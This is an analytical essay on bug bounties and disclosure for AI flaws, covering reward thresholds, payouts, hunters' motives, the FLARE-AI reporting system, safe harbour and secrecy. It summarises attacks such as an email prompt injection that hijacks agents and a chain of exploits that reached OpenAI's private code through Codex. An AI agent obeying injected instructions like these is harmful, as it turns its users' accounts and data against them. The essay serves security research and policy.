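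A reasonable policy would pay for methods that reliably produce seriously dangerous help, leave ordinary jailbreaks unpaid, and provide a simple form for reporting them. OpenAI already does most of this for biology. The form matters because, according to the forum post, many people look for jailbreaks for fun and post them on social media. Anthropic says one aim of its programme is to create a single legitimate channel for reporting public jailbreaks.

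### An attack that works 8% of the time

A prompt injection sent by email that works 8% of the time would fall far below OpenAI's 50% threshold. If OpenAI ran the attack ten times and required five successes, it would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of passing.

An attack that works 8% of the time is still useful to an attacker. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 57% in ten attempts and 98% in 50. The attacker could also email the injection once to each of 1,000 people and hijack about 80 agents. If each hijacking cost its victim $200, the total damage would be $16,000, compared with $100,000 for an attack that worked half the time. The weaker attack would earn no bounty under a strict 50% rule, even though it does about a sixth as much damage.

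The rule does have practical advantages. Staff need only a few runs to confirm an attack that works half the time. They can check a fix almost as quickly, because if the fix had failed, the attack would have only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. They would need roughly 40 failures in a row to be about as confident that they had stopped the attack that works 8% of the time. A high threshold also discourages people from submitting every strange answer they get from a model.

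Software can do most of those runs, however. Suppose a researcher runs the attack 100 times and records eight successes. If the attack worked only 1% of the time, eight or more successes would occur less than once in 100,000 such tests. OpenAI could require a log of the runs from the researcher and then repeat the test automatically. The extra computing would cost little compared with a serious flaw, but someone would still have to check that the logged successes were genuine.

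The rule may be more flexible than it looks. According to programme rules quoted in the forum post, OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. The 8% attack might earn a reward if it stole bank details, but probably not if it moved a meeting. The researcher cannot know in advance how much impact is enough.

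A success rate also depends on the test conditions. An injection might always work on the 8% of users who have connected a certain calendar service and never on anyone else. A researcher who tested random accounts would measure a rate of about 8% and fail, while one who identified the calendar service could reproduce the attack every time and pass, although the danger to the public is the same. The rule therefore rewards researchers for finding out why an attack works, which also helps engineers fix it.

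OpenAI applies the 50% rule to third-party injections. The post's objection is that 50% is far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak, which is a good argument about jailbreaks. A better argument about injections is that one message can reach thousands of people. OpenAI could address this by basing the threshold on harm, with a lower one for attacks that steal money or private data and a higher one for nuisances.

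### Advertised and actual payouts

A bounty's maximum reward is a poor guide to what researchers are likely to earn. On the first day of OpenAI's bounty in April 2023, Fortune (2023) found 14 rewarded flaws with an average payout of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but one of $6,500 raised the average. By spring 2026, Quinn reports, the security programme had rewarded 417 flaws, and its average payout over the previous three months was $590.95, about 0.6% of the advertised maximum of $100,000.

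Most flaws in any programme are minor, so a low average payout is not evidence of unfair treatment. It does mean that an ordinary participant can expect hundreds of dollars rather than the headline sum. The November increase should raise the average, but only the company's later figures can show by how much.

OpenAI's safety programme had paid even less. Quinn found two rewards, averaging $500, within days of the public launch. A later count in the forum post was six rewards, with a recent average of $250, the programme's minimum. If each reward was $500 or less, the six cost OpenAI at most $3,000.

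Six rewards would be very few for nine months or more but unremarkable for the first weeks of a public programme, so how small the number is depends partly on when the programme started. The post gives July 2025, while OpenAI announced the public launch in March 2026. The programme may have run privately in between, which would also explain how it had paid two rewards so soon after the announcement.

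The post gives three possible explanations for the low numbers: OpenAI's products are already robust, too few researchers know about the programme, or OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. It describes the first as the most likely. The public figures don't show how many reports OpenAI rejected or why, so they can't settle which explanation is right. A fourth possibility is that researchers able to hijack an agent may prefer to look for conventional flaws, because the top reward for those is more than ten times larger.

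A case from July 2026 shows how scope can reduce the payment for a serious finding. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe how their team at the security company Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code:

1. They found that OpenAI's help forum, which the company Discourse hosts, used an outdated image-reading program. An Anthropic model helped them find a flaw in it, and by uploading an image they could run their own code on the forum's server.
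2. A mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who logged in to the forum, including OpenAI employees.
3. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code. The team used that account to propose a harmless change, which proved they had access without reading anything sensitive.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and later paid $6,500, the top of the normal range it had listed in 2024. The company explained that the reward covered only the flaw on its own side because its rules excluded testing of the forum.

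The exclusion has a good reason, since OpenAI cannot easily give people permission to attack another company's servers. Its 2024 rules also required researchers to use only their own accounts and to stop if they reached other people's data. If those rules still applied, the team went further than OpenAI allowed. But attackers do not respect a bounty's scope, and the sign-in mistake might have looked minor without the forum. In such cases, a company could pay for the full effect on its own systems and still refuse to reward unauthorised tests elsewhere.

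In November OpenAI applied its new prices to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. The Hacktron team missed the top-up by about a month, because OpenAI had paid it on 1 September. Under the new prices, a critical flaw in ChatGPT could earn a base reward of up to $30,000, although OpenAI might not have rated this one as critical.

Google's payments also suggest that AI flaws are still a small part of the bounty business. Expert Insights reports that Google paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws in the two years to October 2025. Google paid nearly $12 million for flaws of all kinds in 2024 alone. If the AI payments were spread evenly over the two years, they made up about 2% of its bounty spending in 2024.

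Microsoft does not separate AI bounties from others in its annual total. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that the company paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest year, compared with $17 million to 344 the year before. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Microsoft had widened the program's scope in the meantime, which may have brought in more researchers with smaller finds.

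Outsiders have even less information about the jailbreak programmes. Under Anthropic's rules, a participant who earned $35,000 could not tell anyone without permission. Researchers deciding whether to apply therefore cannot learn from earlier participants how often the company pays, or how much it pays for a partly successful jailbreak.

The forum post recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reward for each and the reasons for the decision. This would carry little risk for conventional flaws and repaired agent hijackings. For jailbreaks that still work on other models, a company could leave out the method and publish only the number of reports, the number it paid for and the range of rewards.

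## What outside researchers say about reporting AI flaws

Bug hunters care about money, but slow replies, vague rules and the risk of legal trouble also affect where they work and what they report. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what affected their decisions, which produced 54 factors. They then had 159 hunters rate the factors, and interviewed 24 hunters about their reasons.

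The researchers turned the ratings into scores. If two factors have scores a and b, the chance that a hunter prefers the first is a/(a + b). The table gives the top five factors in each of three groups. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rank | Benefits of bug hunting | Reasons to choose a programme | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money (0.191) | Scope (0.156) | Slow or missing replies (0.130) |
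| 2 | Learning (0.170) | Expected reward (0.120) | Disappointing decisions, such as a lowered severity (0.120) |
| 3 | Enjoyment (0.140) | Reward rules for each kind of flaw (0.117) | Unclear scope (0.082) |
| 4 | Legal safe harbour (0.118) | Familiar technology (0.113) | Poor support from the bounty platform (0.079) |
| 5 | Flexible work (0.095) | Legal safe harbour (0.098) | Duplicates (0.078) |

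There is only a 53% chance that a bug hunter prefers money to learning. Reputation scored 0.048, second to last among ten benefits, so hunters would prefer money to reputation 80% of the time. This casts doubt on economic models in which credit for a find replaces much of the reward, though credit may still matter a lot to someone looking for a first job in security.

Hunters ranked money highly, while Sridhar and Ng found that higher pay drew only a small response. These findings are compatible because the hunters rated how important rewards were, not how much more they would work for a larger one. More than half spent under ten hours a week on bounties, and some may have had no more time.

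In the interviews, 16 hunters recalled disagreeing with a company's decision on a report, usually about its validity, its severity, whether it was a duplicate or whether they could publish it. Five interviewees suspected companies of misleading hunters to avoid paying. Two said they might keep a possible bug to themselves to avoid an argument about scope. Each interviewee discussed only some of the factors, so these counts show that the problems exist but not how common they are. AI programmes probably give hunters more to argue about, because companies have no settled way to recognise a duplicate jailbreak.

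### Who the surveys miss

Akgul and colleagues recruited most of their 159 raters by messaging 586 people who had public reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd. At most 27% of them took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen or annoyed. The researchers also say they probably missed people who wanted to hunt bugs but never managed to start.

Bounty platforms survey their own hunters too, as in Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026). Akgul and colleagues consider such reports marketing and note that nobody has independently verified them. Surveying current hunters is also a poor way to learn why others left.

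The larger limitation is that these hunters mostly worked on conventional software. Akgul and colleagues began collecting data in 2019 and published their paper in January 2023, three months before OpenAI opened its first bounty. Their results on slow replies probably apply to AI programmes, but their ranking of motives may not.

Two interview studies cover people who attack language models. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 interviews with people in various jobs, because few companies then had formal red teams for language models. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concerns researchers who study such attacks. It groups their motives into observing how people attack models outside the laboratory, filling technical gaps, responding to the organisations around them, and making models safer afterwards.

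Payment is not among the four, perhaps because these people already do research for a living. If so, a bounty that forbids publication may deter them more than a low reward would. Their interests also differ from what most bounties test. They said red teaming should cover long, social conversations, while most studies still use single prompts.

### Five problems with reporting forms

Some people who find AI flaws don't know where to send them. For their FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and three people from bounty platforms. The study identifies five problems:

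1. Reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them, and a developer may have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.
2. Recipients accept different kinds of flaw, often without saying so clearly, and use incompatible categories to classify them.
3. Forms collect different information. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53.
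4. Recipients rarely pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.
5. Few systems warn people about evidence that is illegal to possess or send, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated. In the comparison, only the AI Incident Database offered this guidance.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, but it prevents engineers from asking follow-up questions.

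The experts disagreed most clearly about how long report forms should be. People who report flaws wanted few questions and warned that long forms would discourage them, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team. A short form can shift work to engineers, who must write back for the missing facts.

Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, meant to satisfy both groups. It has up to 30 fields but requires only six. Three yes-or-no questions come first: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual material about children. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the system stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities.

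The optional fields help engineers only if people fill them in. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues corrected wording that confused the testers. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or speeds up triage, and left that to future work.

### One report for several developers

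FLARE-AI's main innovation is letting someone send one report to several developers, government agencies and databases. The person selects the affected models, and the software suggests recipients. It produces the report in a standard format that recipients' software can read and convert to the categories they use. It does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

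Attacks that work on one company's model often work on others, as the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues showed. Someone who finds such an attack currently has to fill out a different form for each developer. If they tell only one company, users of the other models remain exposed.

The company that received the report would have little reason to warn its rivals. Avin, Belfield and colleagues described a similar problem with incidents in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021). They proposed letting developers report incidents anonymously through a trusted third party, because a developer that discloses its own failures risks its reputation, especially if competitors keep theirs quiet. FLARE-AI doesn't rely on developers' goodwill, because the person who found the flaw chooses who hears about it.

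Distributing reports more widely also spreads bad ones. If five companies each spend $100 checking the same worthless report, they waste $500. Security researchers in the consultation worried that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. Companies could save more by sharing the results of their checks, but that would require cooperation they currently lack.

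Confidentiality agreements may limit FLARE-AI's usefulness for the most serious jailbreaks. A participant in Anthropic's private programme would probably need the company's permission before sending a jailbreak to other developers.

### Account bans and legal protection

Researchers may also not report a flaw because finding it broke a company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. A company can enforce such terms by closing an account or suing. Some researchers had already lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A ban can end a researcher's other work on the same model.

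According to the 2024 paper, these risks change what people study and publish. Some researchers wait for others to go first, choose milder attacks, or share results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protection they propose. It shows that some researchers have these fears, but not how many.

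Bug bounty hunters in conventional programmes seem less worried about legal threats, which they ranked fifteenth of 16 challenges. But six of the 24 interviewees would not consider a programme without safe harbour, a promise not to sue. Many hunters may feel secure because their programmes already make this promise. People who test AI products outside a bounty often lack that protection.

Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure rules. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a company can stop their work by banning them, even if it never sues.

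The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher testing a jailbreak looks much like a criminal using one. The 2024 paper suggests that companies let trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts, or give banned researchers a transparent way to appeal. Approval would suit academics but could exclude capable hobbyists, such as the Melbourne lawyer who was once Gray Swan's best contestant. Hobbyists could also appeal, but only after losing access.

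Researchers in the United States also sought a change in copyright rules. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally bans bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions every three years. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* describes a proposed exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI, which would have covered tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

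Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption in October 2024. She concluded that companies' control of their platforms, not section 1201, caused the harm to researchers. The Librarian of Congress accepted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). If Perlmutter was right, the exemption would have helped less than its supporters hoped, because companies could still have banned the researchers it protected.

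The decision was not a judgement on the value of the research. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) invites the researchers to apply again with more evidence in the next round, which should end in 2027. The office also renewed an exemption for good-faith security research. That exemption may protect someone who looks for a way to steal data through an AI product, but it is less certain to protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias.

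Some companies now promise to protect researchers who report flaws, but many do not. Only about 12% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied both mentioned AI flaws in their policies and offered safe harbour. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the terms of many prominent AI tools still discouraged research into flaws, and that some researchers had been told to remove parts of their findings. In 2026 the FLARE-AI researchers still described safe harbour as essential.

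### The case for independent testing

In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues argued against relying only on a company's own staff and invited testers, although doing so could avoid most of these disputes. The FLARE-AI study gives four reasons to involve people the company has not hired: there are many more of them, they know about more subjects and communities, they have no conflict of interest, and they can respond quickly when a new problem appears.

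Outsiders found EchoLeak despite Microsoft's long experience of testing, which supports the first two reasons. Independence matters most for findings that would embarrass a company or delay a launch, because a contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to soften them.

However, independent testers have a serious disadvantage. As the 2024 safe harbour paper points out, someone using a public chatbot often cannot tell whether a filter, the model or the interface blocked a request. The company may also change the model before the tester finishes. A right to test and report would not solve either problem, so governments and companies would still need to give testers deeper access through arrangements like AISI's with OpenAI.

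A right to report also does little good if the company ignores the report. Cline acted on Adnan Khan's warnings only after he published the flaw, which is a strong argument for letting researchers publish after a deadline. But the attacker who exploited the flaw seems to have copied the method from Khan's public test project, so researchers need to keep their demonstrations private while they wait.

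### What should stay secret

Secrecy is easier to justify for some AI flaws than for most software bugs. Anyone can reuse a published jailbreak, perhaps on several companies' models. GitLab could publish its password flaw once customers had time to install the patch. But if a jailbreak gets a model to give instructions for making biological weapons, those instructions can still be dangerous after the company blocks the jailbreak.

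Secrecy also spares companies bad publicity and makes their products harder to compare, neither of which helps public safety. Telang and Hydari (2025), in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs*, argue that vendors' control over disclosure can delay patches and leave users unaware of risks. They call for mandatory disclosure standards and stronger government oversight.

Secrecy also makes it harder to train new testers. Of the 24 hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they learned from published reports. Yet hunters ranked a programme's willingness to publish only twelfth of 15 reasons for choosing it. A company can therefore keep its own reports secret without losing many hunters, but if most companies do so, newcomers will have little to learn from. That would be especially harmful to AI companies if the pool of people able to attack agents is as small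 as Gray Swan's chief executive believes.

A sensible disclosure rule would treat the parts of a report separately. Dangerous biological answers should go only to the developer and the relevant authorities, with no date for publication. The developer should share the jailbreak method with government testers and other companies whose models it affects. The developer should let the researcher publish the method once it no longer works on those models. The public could learn much sooner that the flaw existed, which products it affected and how serious it was.

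The company should not be the only judge of what is too dangerous to publish, because it benefits from keeping flaws secret. AISI and CAISI could advise on difficult cases, since both already receive attacks from Gray Swan's contests. The deadline for publishing the basic facts should run from the date of the report, as in OpenAI's 2024 aim to authorise publication within 90 days. If it ran from the date of a complete fix, a company might never have to disclose a jailbreak that it could only partly block.
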